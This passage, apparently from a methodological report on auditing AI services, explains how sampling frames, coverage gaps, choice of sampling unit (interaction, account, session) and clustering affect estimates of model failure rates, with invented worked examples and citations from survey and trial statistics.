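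When one agent calls others, an auditor could assign all the resulting work to the human request that started it, much as the open-segment rule assigns a whole farm to its farmhouse. This requires each agent to pass on an identifier from the original request. If agents don't, the auditor has to treat each request separately or audit only products whose provider can trace the whole chain.

### Regions

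Providers and researchers usually infer a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) did this in *WildChat* for about a million conversations with a free chatbot they ran on OpenAI's models. Their lookup database placed 15.6% of users in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of the three. Anyone there who used ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, would have appeared to OpenAI to be in another country. Some of WildChat's apparent Hong Kong users may also have been elsewhere.

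Company networks and proxy services cause similar errors. Staff in Lyon may reach the internet through a head office in Frankfurt, for example. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the Chinese companies in the distillation case used proxies to get round this.

Wrong locations don't bias a worldwide estimate, because each interaction is still assigned to exactly one region, provided there is a category for unknown locations. The errors matter when the auditor makes a claim about a single country, particularly a small one. Suppose country A has 900,000 interactions with a 1% failure rate and country B has 100,000 with a 3% rate. If 5% of A's interactions are recorded as coming from B, B's records will contain 145,000 interactions and 3,450 failures. B's measured rate will be 2.4% instead of 3%, although the rate for both countries together will still be 1.2%.

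An auditor who can reach every region should use regions as strata and draw some interactions from each. Suppose ten regions have equal traffic, eight with a failure rate of 1% and two with a rate of 6%, so the overall rate is 2%. If she reads 300 interactions from each region, her estimate will have a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points.

Now suppose she can afford to visit only three of the ten regions, drawn at random. She has a 47% chance of drawing no high-failure region and estimating 1%, a 47% chance of drawing one and estimating 2.7%, and a 7% chance of drawing both and estimating 4.3%. The standard error is about one percentage point, four times as large, even if she reads every interaction in the three regions. She can reduce it only by visiting more regions or choosing them better. For example, she could always include the largest regions, as the US Annual Survey of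 Manufactures does with plants of more than 250 employees. She could then sort the rest into groups she expects to be similar and draw from each group.

This assumes she draws the regions at random. An auditor is more likely to end up with the three countries whose regulators can compel the provider to cooperate. The other seven then have no chance of selection, and her estimate applies only to those three.

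### Households and devices

Households are the only candidate that an outsider can sample without the provider's help, because addresses exist independently of the provider. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) cites earlier research which found that in-person surveys of sampled addresses reach more of the general population than other designs. But a household sample misses companies' automated systems, which have no home address. Household members also have to agree to show their logs, and many people won't even answer survey questions. In 2019, response rates to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, ranged from 17% in Finland to 78% in the Netherlands.

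Devices are harder to identify. Meiss and colleagues could count each computer's network hardware as one user because they monitored the dormitory's own network and most students had their own computer. A chatbot provider usually sees only an IP address and some details of the browser. In WildChat, some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation.

Other addresses are shared by many people. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These were 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. Their rule excluded any address with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. That rule makes sense in a study of how individuals change over time, but in an audit it would give the heaviest users no chance of selection.

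### Randomly drawn minutes

A week has 10,080 minutes. Suppose an auditor draws 100 of them at random and examines every interaction whose user message reached the provider's servers during one of those minutes. Each message arrives once, so each interaction falls in exactly one minute and has an inclusion probability of 100/10,080, or about 1%. If a minute contains more interactions than she can read, she can read a random one in a thousand of them and multiply their weights by a thousand.

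She doesn't need to know who sent a message, from which country, or whether the sender was a person or a program. The frame includes logged-out users, accounts opened that morning, and agents without a session identifier. Nobody has to update it, since every new interaction arrives in some minute, just as every new farm occupies some land. Minutes arguably have clearer boundaries than land, because interviewers can misjudge where a segment ends, while the provider's clock leaves little room for dispute about when a minute ends.

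Survey Coverage cites a pre-internet example of sampling by time period from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Interviewers use a watch to sample intervals of time and question the customers who leave a shop during them, so nobody has to list the customers.

Conversations and long agent tasks run across many minutes, so the auditor needs a rule for assigning each one to a single minute. She can use the minute in which it began, but she will then need later records to see how it ended. Even for a single interaction, she may have to read earlier messages to judge whether the reply was a failure.

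Traffic rises and falls over the day and the week. This doesn't bias a random draw, but 100 randomly drawn minutes might by chance include too few weekday mornings. Drawing a fixed number of minutes from each part of the week prevents this. Records from a few convenient hours can't replace such a sample. *SMetric* uses records from two computing clusters between 10:00 and noon on Friday 29 May 2026, a peak period. The records hold the content of requests only in scrambled form, which was enough for a study of scheduling. Even with readable content, they could not have supported an estimate for nights or weekends.

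Hicke and Tomlinson spread their sample much better by drawing about 1,000 conversations at random from each day over six months. The days are strata because the sample includes every day. Since each day contributes about the same number, a conversation on a quiet day is more likely to be selected than one on a busy day, so an overall rate would need weights based on daily traffic.

Use also changes within a period. In the Copilot sample, simple factual questions fell from 62% of tasks in the first ten days to 49% in the last ten, so a sample from April would not describe use in September. Model updates can cause more sudden changes. Zhao and colleagues found that toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023. They believe the main cause was OpenAI's update to its models on 27 June. The users may change too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected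 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

An auditor should therefore sample minutes separately before and after each update and report both failure rates. If traffic is equal each week, and a model fails at 4% for three weeks and its successor at 1% in the fourth, the average for the month is 3.25%, which would mislead anyone deciding whether to use the current model.

The most serious limit is that someone has to record everything in the minutes drawn. If the auditor draws them after the week ends, the provider must have kept the whole week's traffic. If she announces them in advance, the provider needs to keep only 100 minutes, but it could behave differently during them. As a compromise, the provider could hold all traffic for an hour and then learn from the auditor which minutes to save. None of these arrangements would capture traffic that the provider has promised not to store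 at all, or conversations with an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

### What missing interactions do to the estimate

Each of these frames leaves something out, and the effect on the estimate follows from a short formula:

bias = uncovered share × (rate among the covered − rate among the uncovered).

Suppose 15% of interactions come from business customers whose contracts forbid storage. The model fails on 3% of those interactions and 1% of the rest, so the true failure rate is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 3% = 1.3%. The auditor can sample only the other 85% of interactions, so she estimates 1.0%. The formula gives an error of 0.15 × (1% − 3%) = −0.3 percentage points, which makes her estimate almost a quarter too low.

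*Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) used a US telephone survey of about 400,000 adults to work out what an internet-only survey would have found. Unusually, the data covered both internet users and the 15.0% of adults who did not use the internet. Among internet users, 14.8% reported fair or poor health, compared with 38.2% of non-users, so an internet-only survey would have underestimated the national figure of 18.3% by 3.5 points. It would have underestimated smoking by only 0.7 points and overestimated binge drinking by 1.4 points.

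The same missing 15% produced three different biases, one in the opposite direction from the other two. Gaia and colleagues point out that coverage bias depends on the statistic being estimated as well as on the frame. A frame that works for measuring rude replies may therefore not work for measuring dangerous medical advice.

Gaia and colleagues also warn that changes in coverage can look like changes in what is being measured. Suppose the business customers in the example allowed storage last year but have since withdrawn permission. The measured failure rate would fall from 1.3% to 1.0%, and the provider might announce an improvement even though the model had not changed.

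A larger sample would only narrow the auditor's confidence interval around the wrong rate. With 1,000 interactions, her 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.6%, which includes the true rate of 1.3%. With 10,000 it would run from 0.8% to 1.2%, and with a million from 0.98% to 1.02%, both of which exclude the true rate. She also could not detect the problem by studying her sample more closely, because it contains no interactions from the missing group.

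She may still know from the provider's billing records how large that group is, which would put wide limits on the true rate. If the model never fails for the missing 15%, the overall rate is 0.85%, and if it always fails for them, the rate is 15.85%. To narrow the range, she needs evidence or an assumption about those customers.

A second frame can supply the evidence if it reaches the missing interactions. Suppose researchers find a way to draw a random sample of 500 interactions from the business customers, and 3% are failures. Combined with the original 10,000, these give an estimated failure rate of 1.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The 500 interactions improve the estimate more than another million from the first frame would.

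As with the farm list and the map, the auditor has to know which sampled interactions both frames could have reached. A second frame is no use if it leaves out the same units as the first. According to Survey Coverage, US pollsters who dialled random numbers could reach homes with unlisted telephones, which the directory left out, but neither method reached homes without a telephone.

If no second frame is available, the auditor can narrow the claim. Researchers planning a survey of American trucks found that state registration records did not include every truck on the road, so they redefined it as a survey of registered trucks. An auditor could similarly report a failure rate of 1.0% among the interactions that the provider stores, and state that these make up 85% of traffic.

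## How the choice of sampling unit changes the estimate

An auditor with a complete frame still has to decide what to average over. If heavy users encounter failures in a larger share of their interactions than light users do, the failure rate averaged over interactions can be several times the rate averaged over accounts.

A hypothetical service has 100,000 active accounts in one week, each used by one person. Its failure rate is higher for accounts that are used more, perhaps because heavy users give the model longer and harder tasks.

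| Account type | Accounts | Interactions each | Sessions each | Failure rate | All interactions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 450,000 | 900 |
| Regular | 9,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5% | 450,000 | 2,250 |
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1,100 | 44 | 2% | 1,100,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | | 2,000,000 | 25,150 |

The per-interaction rate is 25,150/2,000,000, or 1.26%. In the per-account rate each account counts once, whatever its size, so the three failure rates get weights of 90%, 9% and 1%:

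0.90 × 0.2% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.245%.

The auditor could also work out a failure rate for each session and average those. There are 90,000 light sessions, 90,000 regular ones and 44,000 heavy ones, which gives

(90,000 × 0.2% + 90,000 × 0.5% + 44,000 × 2%)/224,000 = 0.67%.

To find the share of accounts affected, she needs to know how failures are spread across accounts. Suppose they are independent within each class. A light account then has no failures in the week with probability 0.998⁵, so 1.0% of light accounts have at least one. For regular accounts, the share is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, and practically every heavy account has a failure. That makes about 896 + 1,995 + 1,000 = 3,891 accounts, or 3.9% of the total.

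The heavy accounts cause most of these differences. They make up 1% of accounts but produce 20% of sessions, 55% of interactions and 87% of failures.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap between the per-interaction and per-account rates follows an exact formula. Let *N* be the number of interactions in an account and *r* its failure rate, so the account has *N* × *r* failures. If "mean" stands for an average over accounts, the per-interaction rate is mean(*Nr*)/mean(*N*) and the per-account rate is mean(*r*). The covariance of *N* and *r*, a measure of whether they rise and fall together, equals mean(*Nr*) − mean(*N*) × mean(*r*). Dividing that by mean(*N*) gives

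per-interaction rate − per-account rate = cov(*N*, *r*)/mean(*N*).

In the invented service the mean account size is 20. The covariance is the sum of the last column below.

| Account type | Share of accounts | Size minus 20 | Failure rate minus 0.245% (points) | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.90 | −15 | −0.045 | 0.61 |
| Regular | 0.09 | 30 | 0.255 | 0.69 |
| Heavy | 0.01 | 1,080 | 1.755 | 18.95 |
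| Sum | | | | 20.25 |

Dividing 20.25 by 20 gives 1.01 percentage points, which matches 1.26% − 0.245%.

The gap vanishes if all accounts are the same size, if they all have the same failure rate, or if size and failure rate are uncorrelated. In the last case, the matching averages can hide differences in failure rate between accounts. With failure rates of 0.8% for light accounts, 2% for regular ones and 0.5% for heavy ones, both averages would be 0.905%, although the model would fail regular users four times as often as heavy ones.

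The gap is negative if heavy users have a lower failure rate, for example because they have learned to write better prompts. If the light and heavy accounts swapped failure rates, the per-interaction rate would be 0.67% and the per-account rate 1.85%.

Per-interaction and per-account failure rates can also differ when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose it fails on 10% of all messages, and each of 100 people plans to send two but gives up if the first reply is a failure. Ten people give up after one message, so their personal failure rate is 100%. Of the 90 who continue, nine get a failure on the second message, so their personal rate is 50%. The per-interaction rate is 19/190, or 10%, but the per-account rate is (10 × 100% + 9 × 50%)/100 = 14.5%. If each person instead sends one message and repeats it once after a failure, the per-interaction rate is still 10%, but the per-account rate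 is 5.5%. Comparing two models by their per-account rates can therefore mislead an auditor, since part of the difference may come from how users react to a failure.

### Teeth, litters and hospitals

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem since at least 2001 under the name "informative cluster size". Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, define it as a dependence between an outcome and the number of members in the cluster, after allowing for any other variables in the analysis. In one of their examples, pregnant animals that are especially sensitive to a poison have smaller litters and more pups with birth defects. An average over pups then understates the defect rate in the typical litter. Similarly, patients with few teeth left tend to have bad ones.

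In 2001, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed a remedy, which is to draw one member at random from each cluster, analyse that small dataset, repeat the process many times and average the results. In the invented service, a sample of one interaction from each of the 100,000 accounts would contain 245 failures on average, or 0.245%, which is the per-account rate. Later statisticians showed that weighting each member by 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of members in its cluster, gives essentially the same answer with much less computing. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An examination of a method for marginal inference*, explain that an unweighted analysis describes all members, while a weighted one describes typical members of typical clusters.

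Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) point out in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* that clusters with no members count in neither average. For an AI service, these clusters are the accounts that sent nothing all week. They have no failure rate, but an auditor could still include them when calculating the share of accounts affected. If the invented service had another 100,000 dormant accounts, that share would fall from 3.9% to 1.9%.

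The two averages also matter in cluster-randomised trials, where researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) separates a participant-average effect, in which large clusters count for more, from a cluster-average effect, in which all clusters count equally. *Saturation in G* (2026) treats both as weighted averages from the same family. Weighting each cluster by its number of participants, *N*, gives the participant-average effect, and giving every cluster a weight of 1 gives the cluster-average effect. Researchers can choose other weights to suit their question.

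A treatment can appear to work by the cluster average but not by the individual average. *Doubly robust win statistics for hierarchical survival endpoints* (2026) simulates trials of a treatment that helps less in larger clusters. It measures the effect with a win ratio, which is how often treated patients do better than untreated ones divided by how often they do worse, so 1 means no effect. In one setting, the cluster-average win ratio was 1.156 and the individual-average win ratio was 0.998.

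Real trials show smaller differences. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (2025) re-analyses one trial and finds that weighting by inverse cluster size changed the estimates by much less than their margin of error. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* examines TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion policies in British hospitals. For some outcomes the two averages differed by more than 10%, and in each case the cluster-average effect was smaller. The researchers thought chance an unlikely explanation but could not rule it out. They recommended calculating both averages as a simple check. An auditor can do the same, but the check can miss a real dependence on size, as the example with equal averages of 0.905% shows.

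### A different question or the wrong weights

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is off target on average, but people also call an estimate biased when it correctly estimates a different quantity from the one they wanted. Middleton argued in 2008 against analysing cluster averages because they give biased estimates of the effect on individuals, even with many clusters. *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments* (2021) responds that weighting the averages in proportion to cluster size removes the bias, and that unweighted averages usually estimate a different quantity, which may also be of interest.

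An auditor who draws accounts at random, reads everything in them and averages their failure rates will get 0.245% on average, which is correct as a per-account rate. If she reports that "0.245% of replies failed", a reader will calculate that there were 4,900 failures that week instead of 25,150. She can fix this by rewriting the sentence to say that 0.245% is the average failure rate per account.

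Another auditor also wants the per-account rate, but he draws interactions at random, looks up the account behind each one and averages those accounts' failure rates. He gets 1.26% on average, but the per-account rate is 0.245%, so he has to correct the weights in his calculation.

Wrong weights can also produce a rate that measures nothing useful. To save work, an auditor might read at most 20 interactions from each account she draws and pool them all. Across the whole service, this rule would cover 450,000 interactions from light accounts, 180,000 from regular accounts and 20,000 from heavy accounts, with 900, 900 and 400 failures respectively. The pooled rate would be 2,200/650,000, or 0.34%. That rate depends on the cap she chose, and reading more accounts would bring her estimate closer to 0.34% without correcting the error.

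### Size-biased selection

The auditor who looked up accounts through their interactions encountered size-biased selection, in which a unit's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its size. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (Arratia and Goldstein, 2010) illustrates this with a student cafeteria. Of 100 students, 20 ate alone, 30 in pairs, 30 in threes and 20 in fours, occupying 20, 15, 10 and 5 tables respectively. One person sat at 40% of the 50 occupied tables, although only 20% of the students would report eating alone.

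The share of size-*k* units in a size-biased sample is *k* × (their share of all units)/(mean size). Heavy accounts make up 1% of accounts in the invented service, but 0.01 × 1,100/20 = 55% of the accounts that an auditor reaches through random interactions. The average account has 20 interactions, but the account behind a random interaction has 617 on average. If the failure rate never falls as accounts get larger, size-biased selection cannot lower the average failure rate, by an inequality that Arratia and Goldstein use.

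Sampling by moments in time has the same effect. Suppose buses arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average. A passenger who turns up at an arbitrary moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. The gap she arrives in lasts 20 minutes on average, so her average wait is ten minutes rather than five.

An auditor who picks a random moment and examines every session in progress will likewise find too many long sessions. Suppose each interaction in the invented service takes two minutes, so that light and regular sessions last 10 minutes and heavy ones last 50. Heavy sessions are 20% of all sessions but 55% of those in progress at a random moment. The average failure rate of the sessions she examines is therefore 1.26%, compared with 0.67% for all sessions.

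This average equals the per-interaction rate only because every interaction takes the same time. If the heavy accounts run agents that need ten minutes for each interaction, their sessions last over four hours and make up 86% of those in progress, and the average rises to 1.8%. She can correct for this by weighting each session by one divided by its duration, but she can't know the duration until the session ends. She can avoid the problem by reading only the interactions that arrive in randomly drawn minutes.

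### Correcting the weights

Size-biased selection is useful when the auditor plans for it. Suppose she wants the per-interaction rate and has a list of accounts with the number of interactions in each. She can do the following:

1. Draw 400 accounts, giving each a chance proportional to its size. A heavy account's chance is 400 × 1,100/2,000,000 = 22%, and a light one's is 0.1%.
2. Read five random interactions in each account she has drawn.
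3. Divide the failures by the 2,000 interactions she has read.

Each interaction under a heavy account has a 22% × 5/1,100 = 0.1% chance of selection, and so does each interaction under a light one, so she needs no further weights. If a real service had an account with only two interactions, she would read both and give each a weight of 5/2.

This method requires the size of every account before the draw. If the researcher has only last week's counts, each interaction from an account that has since doubled in size needs a weight of two. Accounts opened this week have no earlier count, so she has to put them in a separate stratum.

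If an evaluator doesn't know in advance how many interactions each account has, she can draw accounts with equal probability, read every interaction in them, and divide the total number of failures by the total number of interactions. This ratio estimator requires interaction counts only for the sampled accounts, but it is slightly biased because the total number of interactions also varies from sample to sample.

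With small samples the bias can be serious. About 37% of samples of 100 accounts from the invented service contain no heavy account and give a failure rate near 0.35%. Another 37% contain one heavy account and give about 1.26%. The rest contain two or more, but their rates rise only to between about 1.5% and 1.8%, because additional heavy accounts add interactions as well as failures. The average over all samples is about 1.0%, below the true 1.26%. With 10,000 accounts the bias shrinks to about 0.002 percentage points. Arratia and Goldstein describe a procedure by Midzuno that removes the bias. The auditor draws the first account with probability proportional to size and all the others with equal probability. This again requires every account's size in advance. If the provider publishes the total number of interactions, she can instead estimate the number of failures from her sample and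 divide by that total, which also gives an unbiased estimate.

An auditor who caps how many interactions she reads per account has to correct for the cap by weighting. If she reads *m* of an account's *N* interactions, she weights each one by *N*/*m* to estimate the per-interaction rate. With a cap of 20, the weight is 1 for light accounts, 50/20 = 2.5 for regular ones and 1,100/20 = 55 for heavy ones. The weighted failures in the capped example add up to 900 + 900 × 2.5 + 400 × 55 = 25,150, which is the true total. To estimate the per-account rate, she weights each interaction by 1/*m* instead.

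Household surveys that interview one adult per home use similar weights, because someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen once the interviewer reaches that home, while someone in a home with four adults has a one in four chance. *Weighting the General Social Surveys for bias related to household size* (Stephenson, 1978) describes the adjustment for a long-running survey of American adults.

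### When the auditor learns the size only afterwards

An auditor who samples interactions as they arrive on Monday cannot know how many the same account will send by Sunday. She doesn't need that total to estimate the per-interaction rate. To estimate the per-account rate, she can wait until the week is over, ask the provider for each account's total, *N*, and weight each sampled interaction from that account by 1/*N*.

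Suppose she draws 1,000 interactions and gets the expected mix of 225 light, 225 regular and 550 heavy. Their total weights are 225/5 = 45, 225/50 = 4.5 and 550/1,100 = 0.5, so the estimate is

(45 × 0.2% + 4.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 2%)/50 = 0.245%.

Public health researchers who sample people at the places they visit can adjust for how often each person goes. Jauffret-Roustide, Le Strat and colleagues (2009), in *A national cross-sectional study among drug-users in France*, had no list of drug users. For most of their sample, they listed the services that drug users visit in five cities, drew half-days at those services, and selected people who were there. Someone who came every day was more likely to be present than someone who came once, so interviewers asked people which services they had used during the survey and how often, and the researchers adjusted the weights accordingly. They needed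 selection probabilities only for the services in the sample. *Assessing malaria risk at night-time venues in a low-transmission setting* describes a survey in Namibia in which each person's weight was 1/(*F* × *A*), where *F* was the fraction of people sampled at the event and *A* was the number of days in the past 30 on which the person had gone to that type of venue.

People may misremember how often they used a service, while its provider can count interactions exactly. If the auditor has to rely on users' own estimates, mistakes about light accounts affect the result most, because those accounts carry 45 of the 50 units of weight. Mistakenly doubling the size of every light account raises the estimate from 0.245% to 0.28%, while the same mistake with every heavy account lowers it only to 0.24%.

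Sometimes nobody can tell the auditor how many interactions an account has had, for example because requests reach the provider without an account identifier. The auditor can then estimate the rate per interaction but not the rate per account.

### People with several accounts

In the invented service each account belongs to one person. On a real service one person may hold several accounts, so an auditor who wants a figure about people has to divide each person's weight by the number of accounts they hold (their multiplicity), as with farms that lie in several segments. Birnbaum and Sirken studied this problem in 1965 for patients who attended more than one medical centre, and Sirken developed the method in the following decade. Ayhan warns in *Multiplicity Estimation* that the multiplicity is often hard to obtain, because people forget and records may not contain it.

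Shared accounts complicate this, and so do surveys that cover whole households. *Cross-sectional weighting of longitudinal surveys of individuals and households* (Lavallée, 1995) introduced a general version called the weight share method, and *Correcting for non-response in indirect sampling* (Lavallée, 2001) sets it out in four steps. In the earlier example, Marta has a school account and shares a home account with her son. The auditor samples accounts at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and draws the home account but not the school one.

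1. Give each person in the household an initial weight, the sum of the weights of the sampled accounts they use. Marta gets 1,000 and so does her son.
2. Count every link between the household and any account, in the sample or not. Marta has two and her son has one, which makes three.
3. Divide the sum of the initial weights by the number of links: 2,000/3 = 667.
4. Give that weight to everyone in the household.

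If the sample had included only the school account, Marta's initial weight would have been 1,000 and her son's zero, so each would have received 1,000/3 = 333. Each account has a 1/1,000 chance of selection, so averaged over all possible samples, each person counts 667/1,000 + 333/1,000 = 1 time. The weighted rule for farms that cross segment boundaries uses the same principle.

The auditor needs to know the selection probabilities of the sampled accounts and all the links of each household she reaches. Each household must also have at least one link, so the method excludes families who only use the service without logging in. If Marta doesn't mention her school account, the auditor counts two links instead of three and gives both people a weight of 1,000, which is 50% too high.

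Missing links always push the estimated total up, and Lavallée knew of no "miracle" solution. He suggested estimating the number of links from other information, or adjusting the results to match totals from another source. In *Treatments for link nonresponse in indirect sampling*, Lavallée and Xu (2009) found in a simulation that several adjustments reduced the bias significantly. An auditor could ask the provider to match accounts by phone number or payment card, but this would miss Marta's school account if the school pays for it.

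The same method can turn a sample of staff accounts into estimates about companies. Lavallée and Labelle-Blanchet describe how business surveys draw individual establishments and then extend the sample to everything the parent enterprise owns. The estimates are unbiased but can vary widely from sample to sample, because a few establishments account for much of the economy.

### Which figure suits which question

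To estimate total harm, the auditor should use the per-interaction rate, because multiplying it by the number of interactions gives the number of failures. A company could use this rate to estimate how much faulty code its model wrote last week. But 87% of the failures in the invented service come from 1,000 accounts, some of which might be automated systems whose output nobody reads. If those systems' failures don't matter to her question, she should remove their accounts from the target population rather than switch to a per-account rate to make them count for less.

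The per-account rate better describes a typical user's experience. It is the chance that a random reply to a random user is a failure. But it still averages over very different people, so somebody who expects to send five messages a week would learn more from the 0.2% rate for light accounts.

If one failure can do serious damage, as with dangerous medical advice, the number of people affected matters most. The closest measure is the share of accounts affected, corrected for multiplicity where people have several accounts. This share always needs a stated period because it grows with continued use. If everyone in the invented service kept up the same pace for four weeks, it would rise from 3.9% to about 10%, while the per-interaction and per-account rates would stay the same.

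The share also depends on how failures are spread across accounts. The 3.9% figure assumes that failures are independent within each class. If the same number of failures fell on as few accounts as possible, so that the model failed some users every time and others never, 245 accounts would be affected, or 0.245%. If failures were spread as widely as possible, 4.15% of accounts would be affected. An auditor therefore cannot work out the number of people affected from a failure rate alone.

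She can't work out the share of accounts affected by reading a limited number of interactions from each account either, unless she has a model of how failures cluster. If she reads 20 of a heavy account's 1,100 interactions, she has only a 33% chance of seeing a failure, although almost every heavy account has one. Across the service she would find 2.1% of accounts affected instead of 3.9%. To read everything she would need software, and its mistakes would also accumulate over an account's interactions. A program that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would flag two-thirds of heavy accounts even if the model never failed.

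The average of session rates is the hardest to defend, because it changes with the inactivity limit. If a longer limit merged the heavy accounts' sessions two at a time, the average would fall from 0.67% to 0.53% without any change in the replies. An auditor of coding agents may well want a failure rate per task, but she should define a task directly rather than infer it from pauses in activity.

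Researchers often don't state their choice. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of published trials, found 11 whose methods can target either average, and none clearly stated which one was being estimated. Only three trials in the whole review reported the size of each cluster, so readers usually couldn't check whether the choice mattered. Readers of AI companies' reports face a similar difficulty because some published figures are per user and others per message.

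The choice of sampling unit can change which repair looks worthwhile, for example when the provider can either halve the failure rate for heavy accounts or eliminate failures for regular ones.

| | Per-interaction rate | Per-account rate | Share of accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 1.258% | 0.245% | 3.9% |
| Heavy accounts: failure rate halved | 0.708% | 0.235% | 3.9% |
| Regular accounts: no failures | 1.145% | 0.200% | 1.9% |

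The first repair prevents 11,000 failures a week but leaves almost every heavy user with at least one. The second prevents 2,250 failures but spares about 2,000 people. A provider that chose its measure after the repair could make either one look better, so the auditor should set the estimand before anyone sees the results.

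## How clustering changes the margin of error

An auditor who reads 10,000 interactions, 20 from each of 500 accounts, has a wider margin of error than if she had drawn all 10,000 at random from the whole service. Replies within one account tend to resemble each other, so the twentieth reply from an account usually adds less information than the first reply from a new one.

### Why replies in one account are alike

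People return to the same topics. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax every week will keep seeing its tax errors, while someone who asks only about recipes may never see them. Some accounts send almost the same prompt every time. If a shop's software summarises customer reviews using one template that the model handles badly, the model will probably fail on thousands of reviews. If a provider tests a new model version on 5% of accounts, every reply in those accounts comes from the new version.

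Stored memory and personal settings also make accounts differ. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models through the API, with no user history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API replies but only 35% of the replies users received. On one medical exam question, all four possible answers appeared among the replies users received.

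Each user asked each question only once, so these results can't show how consistent a single account is. Some of the variation may come from differences between the chat products and the API. A simulation in the same study is closer to what an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues gave each of ten simulated users a chat history or a personal profile, then asked the model 514 exam questions on behalf of each user. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without history. A user's history can therefore shift the failure rate across many unrelated questions.

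### The design effect

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is about 0 if interactions in the same account are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of all interactions. If one interaction in an account fails, the chance that another from the same account also fails is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). With a 1% failure rate, that chance is about 6% at *ρ* = 0.05 and 21% at *ρ* = 0.2.

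The effect on the margin of error follows from adding up variances. Let *σ*² be the variance of one outcome (failure or not), and let the auditor read *m* interactions in each of *k* accounts, or *n* = *km* in total. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Each account has *m* variances of *σ*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², so the number of failures in it has variance

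*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If she draws the accounts independently, the variance of all the failures together is *k* times this. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the failure rate:

(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

A simple random sample of *n* interactions would have variance *σ*²/*n*, so the part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. The table applies this to the 500 accounts with 20 interactions each.

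| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error at a 1% failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 5,130 | ±0.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 2,080 | ±0.43 |
| 1 | 20 | 500 | ±0.87 |

Reading more interactions per account (a larger *m*) increases the effective sample size, which always stays below *k*/*ρ*. With 500 accounts and *ρ* = 0.2, that limit is 2,500.

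Real accounts differ in size. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that putting the average size into the simple formula gives too small a design effect. The version for unequal clusters is

1 + [(*CV*² + 1)*m̄* − 1]*ρ*,

where *m̄* is the average cluster size and *CV*, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If the 500 accounts have 20 interactions on average with a standard deviation of 20, then *CV* is 1 and the design effect at *ρ* = 0.05 rises from 1.95 to 2.95.

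In medical trials, the correction for unequal cluster sizes is often small. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* cites research finding that, in one type of trial, unequal cluster sizes rarely reduce efficiency by more than 10%. Trial clusters, such as hospitals or therapists' patient lists, vary far less in size than accounts on an AI service.

### Ten accounts out of a thousand

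In the invented service, which has 100,000 accounts, the average account has 20 interactions and the heavy ones have 1,100. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 accounts with equal probability, reads every interaction in them, and divides the number of failures by the number of interactions. She can expect to read about 20,000 interactions. Her estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for a simple random sample of that size. The design effect is 3.7, so her sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 5,300 interactions.

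Most of the loss comes from the heavy accounts. She can expect to draw ten of them. The true rate is 1.26%, but her estimate will be about 1.0% if she draws five and about 1.4% if she draws 15. To see what each account contributes, she can subtract the failures expected at the overall rate from the account's actual failures. A light account with no failures gives 0 − 0.06 = −0.06, and a typical heavy account gives 22 − 13.8 = 8.2. The variance depends on the squares of these differences, which are 0.004 and 67. The ten heavy accounts cause about 95% of the variance.

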